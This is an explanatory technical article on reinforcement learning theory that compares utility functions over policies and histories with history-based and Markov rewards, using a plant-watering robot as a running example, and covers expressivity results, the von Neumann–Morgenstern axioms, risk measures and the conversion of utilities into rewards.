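# Utility functions over histories and reward functions: what each can express, how large each must be, and the case for specifying utility directly

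## Histories, policies, rewards and utilities

Utility functions and reward functions both specify numerically what an agent ought to do. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a chess program or a person. A utility function assigns one score to a whole course of events or a whole way of behaving. A reward function assigns a score to each step, and the agent aims for a large total. Utility functions come from economics and decision theory, while reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour through trial and error. Adding up the rewards also gives a single score for the whole, and for some tasks the two kinds of function are interchangeable. For other tasks, a utility function can express something that step-by-step rewards cannot. Nearly all the definitions needed to tell these cases apart can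 be illustrated with a household robot that has one chore.

### The loop of action and observation

At each step the robot receives an observation and acts, and the house then produces the next observation. Everything outside the agent counts as its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside it, so even a robot's own motors and sensors belong to the environment.

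The chore is to water a plant exactly once a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a day have three steps: morning, noon and evening. At each step the robot sees only a clock, then either waters the plant or waits.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the basic objects in a form that fits this house directly. A history is the sequence of observations received and actions taken so far, and it is complete if it runs to the end of the interaction. "Morning, water, noon, wait, evening, wait" is a complete history of one day. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such histories, and three of them contain exactly one watering. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each history so far, an action or a probability distribution over actions. Together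 they settle how likely each complete history is. One multiplies along the sequence:

P(h) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

In this formula, e is the environment, π is the policy, and the o's and a's are observations and actions. The clock is deterministic, so every e term equals 1. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step therefore produces each of the eight days with probability 1/8.

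The expected value of a score is its average over histories, weighted by their probabilities. If a day with exactly one watering scores 1 and any other day scores 0, the coin-tossing robot has an expected score of 3/8.

When the scores arrive step by step, their sum over a history is the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an endless stream of rewards of +1, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ = 0.9. Discounting also makes later rewards worth less. If the robot gets +1 for its one watering and γ = 0.9, watering is worth 1 in the morning, 0.9 at noon and 0.81 in the evening, which gives the robot an unintended reason to hurry. The plant example can use the plain sum (γ = 1) because the day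 ends after three steps.

### Four formats

The most general format is a utility over policies, which can assign any number to each policy in a given environment. For example, it could assign higher numbers to policies that make a robot water once a day at an unpredictable hour. Unpredictability is a property of the policy, not of any single day, because a day with a noon watering looks the same whether the robot picked noon at random or waters at noon every day.

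A utility over histories assigns one number to each complete history, and a policy's score is the expected value of that number. To specify "exactly once", the owner need only write U(h) = 1 if the history contains exactly one watering and U(h) = 0 otherwise. For a month, U could count the days that meet this condition, or equal 1 only if all thirty do. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a similar task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*: reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else at least reach a subgoal in under twenty. The format is natural but has had little general treatment in reinforcement learning. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tentatively claims to be the first work to formulate a general class of utility functions rigorously in the history-based setting.

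A history-based reward is a number assigned at each step that may depend on everything that has happened so far. For the plant, the owner can give +1 for the first watering of the day, −1 for every further watering and 0 for waiting. The day's total is then 0 with no waterings, 1 with one, 0 with two and −1 with three. This is still fairly natural, but the owner has had to turn a condition on the whole day, that the plant is watered exactly once, into rewards for individual steps, with the −1 rewards penalising extra waterings.

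A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state, where a state is a description of the situation at one step. If the state is the clock reading, watering at noon adds the same amount to the total whether or not the robot watered in the morning. For a noon-only day to beat a dry day, that amount must be positive, but then a day with both a morning and a noon watering beats a morning-only day. So no Markov reward on the clock reading can rank all three single-watering days above the other five. It can still rank one of them first, since with +1 for watering in the morning and −1 for watering later, the best policy waters exactly once, always in the morning.

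Fixing this takes only a "watered today" flag in the state, set at the first watering and cleared at midnight. The rule "+1 for watering when the flag is down, −1 when it is up" is then a Markov reward with the same totals as the history-based one. A reward machine does this in general. It is a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed list of internal conditions and rules for moving between them, and it gives rewards according to its current condition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its role as keeping enough memory to turn a history-based reward back into an ordinary Markov one. As *Reward Machines* (2020) explains, the same step in the house can then earn different rewards after different histories, provided that a finite set of patterns is enough to classify those histories. Tasks like this one, whose reward depends on the past, are arguably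 the norm in practice, according to *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020).

Whether "exactly once" is a Markov task thus depends on how the state is chosen. Under the textbook definition, a state must include every aspect of the past that affects the future, including future rewards, so a clock reading alone would not qualify as a state for this chore. Abel and colleagues instead fix the environment and its states first and then look for a reward, so the clock-only robot is a valid example under their approach. Any limit on what Markov rewards can express is therefore relative to a given set of states.

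| Format | What gets a number | Score of policy π |
|---|---|---|
| Utility over policies | a policy | J(π), any number |
| Utility over histories | a complete history h | E[U(h)] |
| History-based reward | the history hₜ up to step t | E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ r(hₜ)] |
| Markov reward | latest state, action, next state | E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] |

(E stands for expected value, Σ for the sum over steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

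Each row of the table is a special case of the row above it. A Markov reward is a history-based reward that ignores all but the latest step. A history-based reward gives each complete history a return, which is a utility over histories if the sum is finite. A utility over histories gives each policy one number, its expected utility. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formats in this way, including functions from policies to numbers, functions from trajectories (histories) to numbers, reward machines and Markov rewards. It considers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone, and notes that many but not all of its results carry over to policies that use the history.

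### The function and the signal

The word "reward" runs two questions together: which function scores the behaviour, and whether the agent receives that score as a signal. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reward is both. It is a number that passes from the environment to the agent, and its computation always lies outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. (The agent may know perfectly well how the computation works.)

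The term "reward function" is best kept for the rule, and "reward signal" for the number that reaches the agent, because either can easily be used without the other. The owner could simulate fifty policies, score each with a reward function and install the highest-scoring one, and the installed robot would never receive a reward. The owner could also score each day with the exactly-once utility and send the robot that number every evening, which would make a utility over histories the source of the reward signal.

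Even "received" can mean two things. The agent's own observations may contain the reward or let the agent compute it, a case Bowling and colleagues call subjective goals. Alternatively, an outside observer may supply the reward, which they call objective goals. The difference matters in the plant example because the owner may see a puddle on the floor that the robot, with its clock, cannot see. Abel and colleagues separate the same stages using a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first has a task in mind, in whatever form, and only then looks for a reward that conveys it to Bob.

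A reward signal can also include hints that guide learning. An extra +0.1 for moving towards the tap might help the robot learn faster, though the owner does not care about the tap. The textbook advises against putting such hints in the reward, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and lose the game.

### Three strengths of "express"

A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference over behaviour, so two functions mean the same thing when they produce the same preferences. Doubling every score in the watering example leaves the meaning unchanged, because it changes no comparison between policies. A format can therefore express a task if some function in that format produces the wanted preference, though people differ in how much of that preference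 they require.

The weakest requirement is that the function gives the desired policy the highest score. A stronger requirement is that it picks out the desired set of acceptable policies. In the main version that Abel and colleagues use, every acceptable policy gets the top score and every other policy gets strictly less. In a looser version, acceptable policies may differ in score, as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. The strongest requirement is that the function ranks all policies in the desired order. A conversion from one format to another is lossless if it preserves this full ranking.

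Three policies show how the weakest demand differs from the strongest. The policy Once waters in the morning only, Never does not water, and Always waters at all three steps. The owner prefers Once to Never and Never to Always, because one dry day does little harm while a flooded pot rots the roots. The exactly-once utility gives Once a score of 1 and the other two 0, so it identifies the best policy but wrongly treats neglect and flooding as equally bad. No other pass-or-fail score would rank all three correctly. Subramani and colleagues make this point for formulas that are either true or false of a history. When neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, such a formula cannot put three policies in strict order, because it allows only two scores.

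A fourth policy waters only at noon, and the owner likes it just as much as Once. This policy illustrates the middle demand.

| Policy | Exactly-once utility | Reward with "watered today" flag | Clock-only reward (+1 morning, −1 later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the morning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Once, at noon | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The best policy under the clock-only reward is acceptable, but this reward ranks the equally acceptable noon policy below neglect. The exactly-once utility correctly identifies which policies are acceptable but ranks the policies incorrectly. Only the reward with the flag meets all three demands for these four policies.

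Subramani and colleagues use the full ranking of policies, including bad ones, as their standard because training often fails to reach the best policy. A function that ranks the imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to give a useful training signal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than never leaving the start.

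### The reward hypothesis

Most of this literature debates Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of the numerical rewards an agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports it with examples: a robot learning to walk is rewarded in proportion to its forward motion, an agent in a maze receives −1 per step until it escapes, and a robot receives +1 for each empty can it collects. These examples show that the format has been flexible in practice, but they do not show that it can express all goals.

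The hypothesis as stated is too vague to prove or refute. "Goals and purposes" could mean a best policy, a set of acceptable policies or a full ranking, and "received" can be read in two ways. Bowling and colleagues give the hypothesis a precise, strong reading: for any preferences over probability distributions of histories, there must exist a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ (which may vary from step to step) that rank policies exactly as those preferences do. Whether such a pair exists depends on which axioms the preferences satisfy.

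## What is lost between a utility over policies and a utility over histories

A utility function over policies can capture almost anything an owner could want of an agent, with only exotic exceptions. Even though the owner may choose the numbers freely, some preferences that many sensible people hold can't be expressed as a utility function over histories.

### Putting numbers on policies

Any ranking of finitely many policies that covers every pair and contains no cycles can be expressed in numbers by assigning each policy the number of policies ranked below it. Tied policies get equal numbers. If the watering robot remembers its day and never randomises, its policy specifies one decision for the morning, one at noon for each of the two possible mornings, and one in the evening for each of the four ways the day could have gone so far. That makes seven yes-or-no decisions and 2⁷ = 128 policies,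 so the numbers 0 to 127 are enough for any such ranking the owner might have.

Randomised policies form a continuum, and some rankings of a continuum have no numerical form. Suppose the owner cares first about the probability x that the robot waters in the morning, and uses the probability y that it waters at noon only to break ties. Mathematicians call this ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function from policies to real numbers reproduces such a ranking. Applied to the plant, the proof has four steps:

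1. Suppose some function J did reproduce it. For each x, the policy with y = 1 beats the policy with y = 0, so the scores J(x, 0) and J(x, 1) mark out an interval of positive length.
2. Any policy with a larger x beats every policy with a smaller x, so the intervals for different values of x never overlap.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. Picking one fraction from each interval gives every x between 0 and 1 a fraction of its own.
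4. There are too few fractions for this. One can arrange all fractions in a single endless list, but no such list holds all the real numbers between 0 and 1. So J does not exist.

The failure depends on infinite precision. A robot that stores x and y to two decimal places has only 101 × 101 pairs to choose from, and the score 10,100x + 100y ranks them all correctly. An owner might also reconsider the preference itself, since following it means giving up every noon watering for a one-in-a-billion improvement in the mornings.

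### Why a utility over histories is an average

Written out term by term, a policy's expected utility is

J(π) = P(h₁)U(h₁) + P(h₂)U(h₂) + …

The score is therefore linear in the probabilities of the histories. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin at dawn, then follows policy π₁ for the day with probability p and π₂ otherwise. Its score is pJ(π₁) + (1 − p)J(π₂), which lies between J(π₁) and J(π₂), or equals both if they are the same. A robot that remembers its day could toss all its coins at dawn, so each of its randomised policies is equivalent to a lottery over the 128 deterministic ones and cannot outscore the best of them. Under a utility over histories, such a robot therefore never needs to randomise to get the highest score.

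The linearity does not extend to the chance of watering at each step. A robot with no clock and no memory waters with the same probability q every time. Its chance of watering exactly once is 3q(1 − q)², which is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1 and peaks at 4/9 when q = 1/3. Randomising helps this robot only because it sometimes produces a day with one watering, which neither of its deterministic policies can do.

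Suppose the robot now has one cup of water for two equally thirsty plants, one belonging to Ann and one to Ben. Ann's plant gets the water in history A, and Ben's gets it in history B. The owner thinks A and B are equally good, but would rather the robot chose by a fair lottery, because then Ann and Ben have the same chance. A utility over histories that ranks A and B equal has U(A) = U(B) = u for some number u, so the lottery has expected utility ½u + ½u = u. It therefore can't rank the fair lottery above A and B.

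A utility over histories can't express the opposite preference either, for the same reason. Subramani and colleagues consider regularised objectives, which add to each step's reward a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, such as the penalty in language-model training for straying from a reference model. With a term that penalises randomness, the lottery ranks below both outcomes, but an average of their utilities can't be lower than both. Their other example is a minimum standard. An owner might want Ann's plant to have at least an even chance of the water and not care about anything beyond that. Then A ties with the fair lottery, so U(A) = ½U(A) + ½U(B), which forces U(A) = U(B) even though the owner prefers A to B.

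### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which preferences an expected utility can represent. Their theorem covers lotteries over any set of outcomes, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) applies it to agents by taking whole histories as the outcomes. In the statement below, L, M and N are lotteries over histories, and pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that runs L with probability p and N otherwise.

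- **Completeness.** For any L and M, either L is at least as good as M or M is at least as good as L.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity.** If M ranks between L and N, some p makes pL + (1 − p)N exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

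Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility over histories. That utility is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

The preference for the fair lottery violates independence. A and B tie, so independence requires ½A + ½B to tie with ½B + ½B, which is B, but the owner ranks ½A + ½B above B. The other three axioms hold, because the score 4p(1 − p), where p is Ann's chance of getting the water, represents the owner's preference and varies smoothly with p. The lexicographic owner violates continuity instead. This owner ranks a sure noon watering with no morning watering above a dry day and below a morning watering. Yet any lottery between a dry day and a morning watering beats the sure noon watering if it gives the morning watering a positive chance, so no probability makes the owner indifferent.

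Some ordinary engineering objectives also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a constrained task, in which the agent maximises the average of one total, r₁, while keeping the average of another, r₂, at zero or above. Suppose the histories LL and RL each have r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1, and the history RR has r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. An even lottery between RL and RR averages r₁ = ½ and r₂ = 0, so it meets the limit and ranks above LL, which does not. Mixing each option evenly with RR reverses the ranking, because both mixtures meet the limit and the one containing LL averages r₁ = ½, while the other averages only ¼.

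The usual defence of independence is that the two lotteries in the axiom differ only if the p-branch comes up. The other branch holds N either way, so N should not affect the comparison. Someone who values the fair lottery will deny this, because for them Ben's lost chance is part of what makes it acceptable that Ann won. Bowling and colleagues find the intuition behind independence powerful, but note that it was historically the axiom that made people sceptical of the theorem. Subramani and colleagues wonder whether formats beyond utilities over histories offer much to anyone who accepts continuity and independence and judges policies only by the histories they make likely.

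### What the agent would have done

A utility over histories scores a policy only by the histories it makes likely, which limits the preferences it can express. Two policies may both water every morning and then wait, and differ only in whether the robot would water at noon after a dry morning. Neither ever has a dry morning, so both produce the same history with certainty, and every utility over histories gives them the same score. The 128 deterministic policies produce only eight possible days, and each day comes from 16 of them. A utility over policies can rank those 16 however the owner likes.

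Bowling and colleagues explicitly assume the restriction, which makes policies interchangeable if they induce the same distribution over histories. That seems right if the mornings are never dry. Usually, though, an owner who cares about the backup plan suspects that the tap might jam one day. If the environment includes a 1% chance of a jam, the dry morning has positive probability, and the robot with the backup plan has higher expected utility under the exactly-once utility. Only a utility over policies can express the preference of an owner who wants the backup plan even where a jam is impossible.

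### Variety of behaviour

Sometimes the owner wants variety: a robot that explores every room, or one that divides its time as a human demonstrator did. Researchers usually write such goals in terms of the occupancy, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The ordinary expected return is a weighted sum of these shares, with the rewards as weights, so it is linear in d. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that one can then solve the task by finding the best occupancy and deriving a policy from it. A general-utility decision process replaces the weighted sum with any function f(d). If f is convex and the agent minimises it, the process is called a convex decision process. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial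 Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives examples of f: for exploration it is the negative entropy Σ d log d, for imitation it is the squared distance from a demonstrator's occupancy, and for adversarial tasks it is the worst of several possible costs. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any real-valued function of the occupancy, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) requires only that f be differentiable.

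Whether a utility over histories can express such a goal depends on when the averaging happens. Santos and colleagues distinguish an objective that applies f to the visits within each run and then averages the results, E[f(d)], from one that averages the visits over all runs and then applies f, f(E[d]). The two agree when f is linear and can differ otherwise. For example, suppose a robot must enter room A or room B, after which the door locks for good, and its owner uses entropy to measure how even its coverage is.

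| Policy | Average of each run's entropy | Entropy of the average visits |
|---|---|---|
| Always room A | 0 | 0 |
| Always room B | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The middle column is a utility over histories, since it gives each history a number and averages those numbers. The last column is again the fair-lottery preference, which no utility over histories reproduces. An owner with a thousand robots may well want the last column, because the coin-tossing fleet covers both rooms. An owner with one robot probably wants the middle column, and Santos and colleagues argue that judging performance on a single run is more common in practice. They also show that for some tasks judged on a single run, policies that use the whole history do strictly better than any that use only the current state and time. If only the average visits count, some policy that uses only the current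 state is always good enough.

A nonlinear f makes training harder because the value of visiting a state changes as the policy changes. An ordinary reward for entering a room stays fixed throughout training, but under an entropy objective, another visit is worth more if the policy rarely enters that room. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) estimates the current policy's occupancy and uses the slope of f there as a temporary reward.

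Some utilities over histories cannot be expressed as a function of occupancies, f(d). Suppose one robot tosses a coin at dawn to decide whether to water only in the morning or only at noon, and another tosses a coin to decide whether to water at both times or not at all. If the state is the clock reading, both robots water with probability 1/2 in the morning, 1/2 at noon and 0 in the evening, so their occupancies are identical and every f(d) gives them the same score. The exactly-once utility gives the first robot 1 and the second 0. So for agents with memory, utilities over histories and functions of occupancies can each express preferences that the other cannot, and a utility over policies can express both kinds.

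### Aversion to risk

Many people assume that expected utility cannot represent caution. It can represent a good deal of it. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that should spread its time evenly over three rooms, where each attempt to enter the third room may break it. Each run has a cost z, lower for more even coverage, and the robot minimises the entropic risk measure

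(1/β) ln E[exp(βz)].

A small β makes the robot try for the third room, and a large β makes it shuttle between the two safe rooms. The logarithm preserves order, so for a fixed β this measure ranks policies exactly as E[exp(βz)] does. Averaging the utility U(h) = −exp(βz(h)) over histories in the ordinary way therefore expresses the same caution.

A penalty on variance is different, because variance contains the square of an average: Var[X] = E[X²] − (E[X])². Let X be 1 for a good day and 0 for a bad one, and score policies by E[X] − 2Var[X]. A certain bad day scores 0 and a certain good day scores 1. A one-in-four chance of a good day scores 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, which is worse than a certain bad day. No utility over histories gives this ranking, because it would score the gamble at an average of the two days' utilities, which cannot be below the lower one. This hardly seems a loss,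 since few owners, on reflection, would give anything up to remove a chance of a good day.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a case where a utility over histories can still single out the best policy. Chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then picks 0 or 1. Always picking 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with variance 0.25, while picking the opposite of what chance gave makes the total exactly 1 every time. Once the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, picking the opposite is best. They trace the difficulty for Markov rewards to their temporal axiom, not to independence, and remove it by adding the first result to the state. A utility over histories can single out this policy without that change, by giving 1 to histories with a total of exactly 1 and 0 to all others. However, it cannot match the variance-penalised ranking of all the other policies.

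### Describing the outcomes more finely

A defender of utilities over histories can reply that these failures come from describing the outcomes too coarsely. "Ann's plant gets the water after a fair toss" and "Ann's plant gets the water because the robot favours Ann" are different outcomes, and U can assign them different utilities. The owner can then prefer the toss because it leads to better outcomes, without having to prefer a mixture of two equally good outcomes to either one alone.

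The reply works if the robot tosses a real coin and observes how it lands. The history then contains the toss, and U can give 1 to days on which the robot tosses the coin and obeys it, and 0 to all others. But one toss does not show whether the coin is fair. If the coin had two heads, Ann would win every day and U would still be 1.

If the lottery happens inside the policy, the reply is much less convincing. The robot waters Ann's plant with probability ½, but the history records only that it watered Ann's plant. To make the outcomes differ, the history would also have to record the probability, as in "watered Ann's plant, chosen with probability ½". A utility over such records does express the owner's preference, but the records now contain part of the policy, so this is largely a utility over policies. The axioms also become strange, because they require the owner to rank every lottery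 over outcomes, including some that no policy could produce. For example, no policy could yield "watered Ann's plant, chosen with probability ½" for certain, because a robot that is certain to water Ann's plant does not choose it with probability ½.

A utility over a longer history, say thirty days, can reward an even split of fifteen waterings each. But strict alternation achieves this every month, while a fair daily coin toss does so only about 14% of the time, so the utility would rank alternation above the coin toss. That is a different preference, though it may be what some owners wanted.

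### Moving to another house

A utility over policies can express more than a utility over histories, but the scores for the 128 policies apply to only one house. Suppose the owner gives 1 to the policy "water in the morning, then wait" and moves to a house where the tap is dry until noon. The same policy now leaves the plant dry, but its score is still 1, so the owner has to score all the policies again.

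The exactly-once utility applies unchanged in the new house, provided the history records whether water actually came out. It scores days, and the new house only alters which days each policy makes likely. One utility over histories therefore scores every policy in every environment that has the same observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues build this into their definition of a goal, which does not refer to the environment. They also complain that defining a goal directly as a way of behaving requires too little intelligence from the agent, because it need only carry out the policy that defines the goal. Whoever wrote the ranking has already done the hard work of finding out which behaviour suits this particular house.

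Some utilities over policies can be reused in other environments. Anyone can apply "maximise the entropy of the average visits" or a variance penalty in a new house with the same states and actions, because the score is computed from the distribution over histories or visits. A preference about what the robot would do after a dry morning that never comes can't be computed from either distribution, so the owner must state it in terms of the policy itself.

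## Turning a utility over histories into rewards, and back

If the interaction has a fixed last step, a utility over histories can be converted into a history-based reward, and back, without changing the ranking of any two policies. Converting a utility into rewards is harder when the interaction has no last step. If each reward can depend only on the latest step, many utilities can't be expressed as rewards.

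### Interactions with a last step

The return of a history is already a utility, so turning rewards into a utility takes only addition. If r(hₘ) is the reward after the first m steps of a history, and the interaction lasts n steps, then

U(hₙ) = r(h₁) + r(h₂) + … + r(hₙ).

From noon onwards, a robot that maximises utility also chooses the same actions as one that maximises future reward. The robot's expected utility at noon is its morning reward plus the reward it can expect from then on, and nothing it does later changes the morning reward.

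The simplest way to convert a utility function into rewards is to give zero reward until the last step, and then a reward of U(hₙ). The rewards then sum to U(hₙ), as required. But a robot learning by trial and error gets no feedback until the end, and that single number doesn't indicate which actions earned it.

Another conversion pays out along the way. The owner picks any policy π′ as a reference and writes V(h) for the expected utility if the history so far is h and the robot follows π′ from there. The first reward is V(h₁), and each later reward is the change in V:

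r(hₘ) = V(hₘ) − V(hₘ₋₁).

When one adds these rewards, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

V(h₁) + [V(h₂) − V(h₁)] + … + [V(hₙ) − V(hₙ₋₁)] = V(hₙ) = U(hₙ).

The last equality holds because π′ takes no actions after the final step, so the expected utility is the utility of the finished history.

Suppose the watering robot's day has only two steps, morning and evening, and the reference policy waters with probability 1/4 at each step. The exactly-once utility stays the same. After a morning watering, the day succeeds if the robot waits in the evening, which the reference policy does with probability 3/4, so V and the morning reward are both 3/4. If the robot then waits, V rises to 1 and the evening reward is 1/4. If it waters again, V drops to 0 and the evening reward is −3/4. The table gives the morning and evening rewards for all four possible days under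 this reference policy and two others.

| Day | U | Pay at the end | Reference: always wait | Reference: always water | Reference: water with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, water | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 3/4, −3/4 |
| Water, wait | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Wait, water | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| Wait, wait | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1/4, −1/4 |

Each pair adds up to U. With "always wait" as the reference policy, the conversion gives back the owner's handwritten history-based reward. With "always water", it rewards the robot for waiting in the morning, because that policy will water in the evening whatever the robot did earlier.

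At any point in the day, the expected remaining reward under a policy π equals the expected utility of continuing with π minus the expected utility of switching to the reference policy π′. The subtracted term is the same for every π, so the choice of reference policy does not affect which behaviour is best.

Bowling and colleagues avoid the reference policy by assigning utilities directly to unfinished histories. The reward for a step is then the history's utility after that step minus its utility before it.

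If the agent discounts later rewards by γ per step, the owner can cancel the discount by multiplying the reward at step m by γ¹⁻ᵐ. This correction is harmless when the interaction is short.

### Interactions without a last step

Adding up the discounted rewards still works for an endless interaction if the rewards are bounded. If every reward has absolute value at most l, the sum converges and its absolute value is at most l/(1 − γ). The sum therefore defines a bounded utility over infinite histories that ranks policies as the rewards do.

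In the other direction, paying at the end is no longer possible. The reference-policy rewards, corrected for the discount, are

r(hₘ) = γ¹⁻ᵐ [V(hₘ) − V(hₘ₋₁)].

The discounted sum of the first n rewards is V(hₙ), the expected utility if the agent switches to π′ after step n. In the finite case, switching makes no difference after a certain step. In the infinite case, the conversion works only if the difference made by switching approaches zero as n grows.

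One condition that guarantees this is that the effect of later choices on expected utility shrinks to 0. More exactly, after any history of m steps, no two policies differ in expected utility by more than a bound f(m), which goes to 0 as m grows. For any policy π, the expected value of V(hₙ) is then within f(n) of π's expected utility. In the limit, the expected return equals the expected utility, so the conversion is lossless.

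Even so, the rewards can grow without bound while the utility stays bounded. Suppose an agent can choose a or b at each step, and choosing a at step m adds βᵐ to the utility, for some β between 0 and 1. Under the reference policy "always b", choosing a at step m raises V by βᵐ, so its reward is γ¹⁻ᵐβᵐ. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the reward is 0.9 at the first step and about 179 at the tenth, although the utility never exceeds 9. An owner who is free to choose the discount can set γ = 0.9 and give a constant reward of 0.9 for each a.

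That remedy fails if choosing a at step m adds 1/m² to the utility, because 1/m² shrinks more slowly than the powers of any fixed γ below 1. The utility never exceeds 1.65, but with γ = 0.9 the reward for choosing a is 3.4 at step 100 and about 32,000 at step 200. No bounded reward with a constant discount can express this utility, since bounded rewards after step m can change the return only by an amount proportional to γᵐ. The discount would have to vary with time, which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* allows by giving the steps any non-negative weights whose sum is finite. With weights of 1/m², a reward of 1 for each choice of a is enough.

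### One mistake at any time

Some utilities don't satisfy the condition that the future stops mattering. Suppose a robot guards a password and at each step chooses either a (keep it secret) or b (disclose it). The utility is 1 if the robot chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. Even after a million steps of secrecy, choosing b makes the utility 0 instead of 1, so no bound f(m) shrinks to 0.

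If the reference policy is "always b", it discloses the password at the next step whatever the history so far, so V is 0 everywhere and every reward is 0. All policies then tie, even though "always a" has utility 1 and many others have utility 0. The same happens with any reference policy that is certain to choose b eventually, such as one that tosses a fair coin at each step.

With "always a" as the reference policy, the conversion succeeds. V is 1 as long as the robot has not yet chosen b, and 0 afterwards. This gives the following rewards:

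- The first step earns 1 for a and 0 for b.
- If the robot first chooses b at a later step m, it gets −γ¹⁻ᵐ.
- Every other step earns 0.

A robot that always chooses a gets a return of 1. A robot that first chooses b at step m ≥ 2 gets 1 − γᵐ⁻¹ × γ¹⁻ᵐ = 0, and one that starts with b also gets 0. The return therefore equals the utility on every history, so both rank all policies the same way.

So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The conversion works exactly when, for every policy π, the expected value of V(hₙ) approaches π's expected utility as n grows. With "always a" as the reference, the expected value of V(hₙ) is the probability that π has kept the secret for n steps, which approaches the probability that π keeps it forever. With "always b" as the reference, it is 0 for every n.

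Success comes at the price of enormous penalties. With γ = 0.9, a first disclosure costs 1.1 at step 2, 2.6 at step 10 and about 34,000 at step 100. A cleverer conversion cannot avoid this growth. Suppose some rewards, none larger than l in size, reproduced the ranking. A history with its first b at step m + 1 agrees with the all-a history for m steps, so their returns differ by at most

2l(γᵐ + γᵐ⁺¹ + …) = 2lγᵐ/(1 − γ).

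As m grows, the returns of the failed histories approach the return of the perfect history. All failed histories must tie, so they share a single return, which must then equal the perfect history's. This contradicts the ranking, which places failed histories strictly below the perfect one.

Bounded rewards can still pick out the best policy. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for b makes "always a" the unique best choice, with a return of 10 when γ = 0.9. Disclosing the password once, at step 100, reduces that return by about 0.00003. This does not matter if training produces a perfect agent, but if the agent is slightly imperfect, the reward barely penalizes it for such a leak.

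### Continuity and the existence of a best policy

The password utility is not continuous. A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the best and worst utilities among all possible continuations of its first n steps both approach the utility of that history as n grows. For the all-a history, the best continuation always has utility 1 and the worst always has utility 0, so the worst never approaches the history's own utility.

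Bounded rewards with a fixed discount below 1 always produce a continuous utility, because two histories that agree for a long time have nearly equal returns. With finitely many actions and observations, every continuous utility meets the condition that the future stops mattering, so it converts to history-based rewards under any reference policy, though those rewards may be unbounded.

Continuity also guarantees that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends an idealised reinforcement learner called AIXI to general utilities, requires continuity for this reason and gives an example without continuity in which no policy is best. An agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step. The first time it chooses 1, at step t, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/t, and it gets no other reward. Rewards are not discounted. Choosing 1 for the first time at step 2 yields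 0.5, and doing so at step 100 yields 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever yields 0. Randomising when to choose 1 does not help, because the expected reward is still below 1, and choosing 1 at a late enough fixed step yields more.

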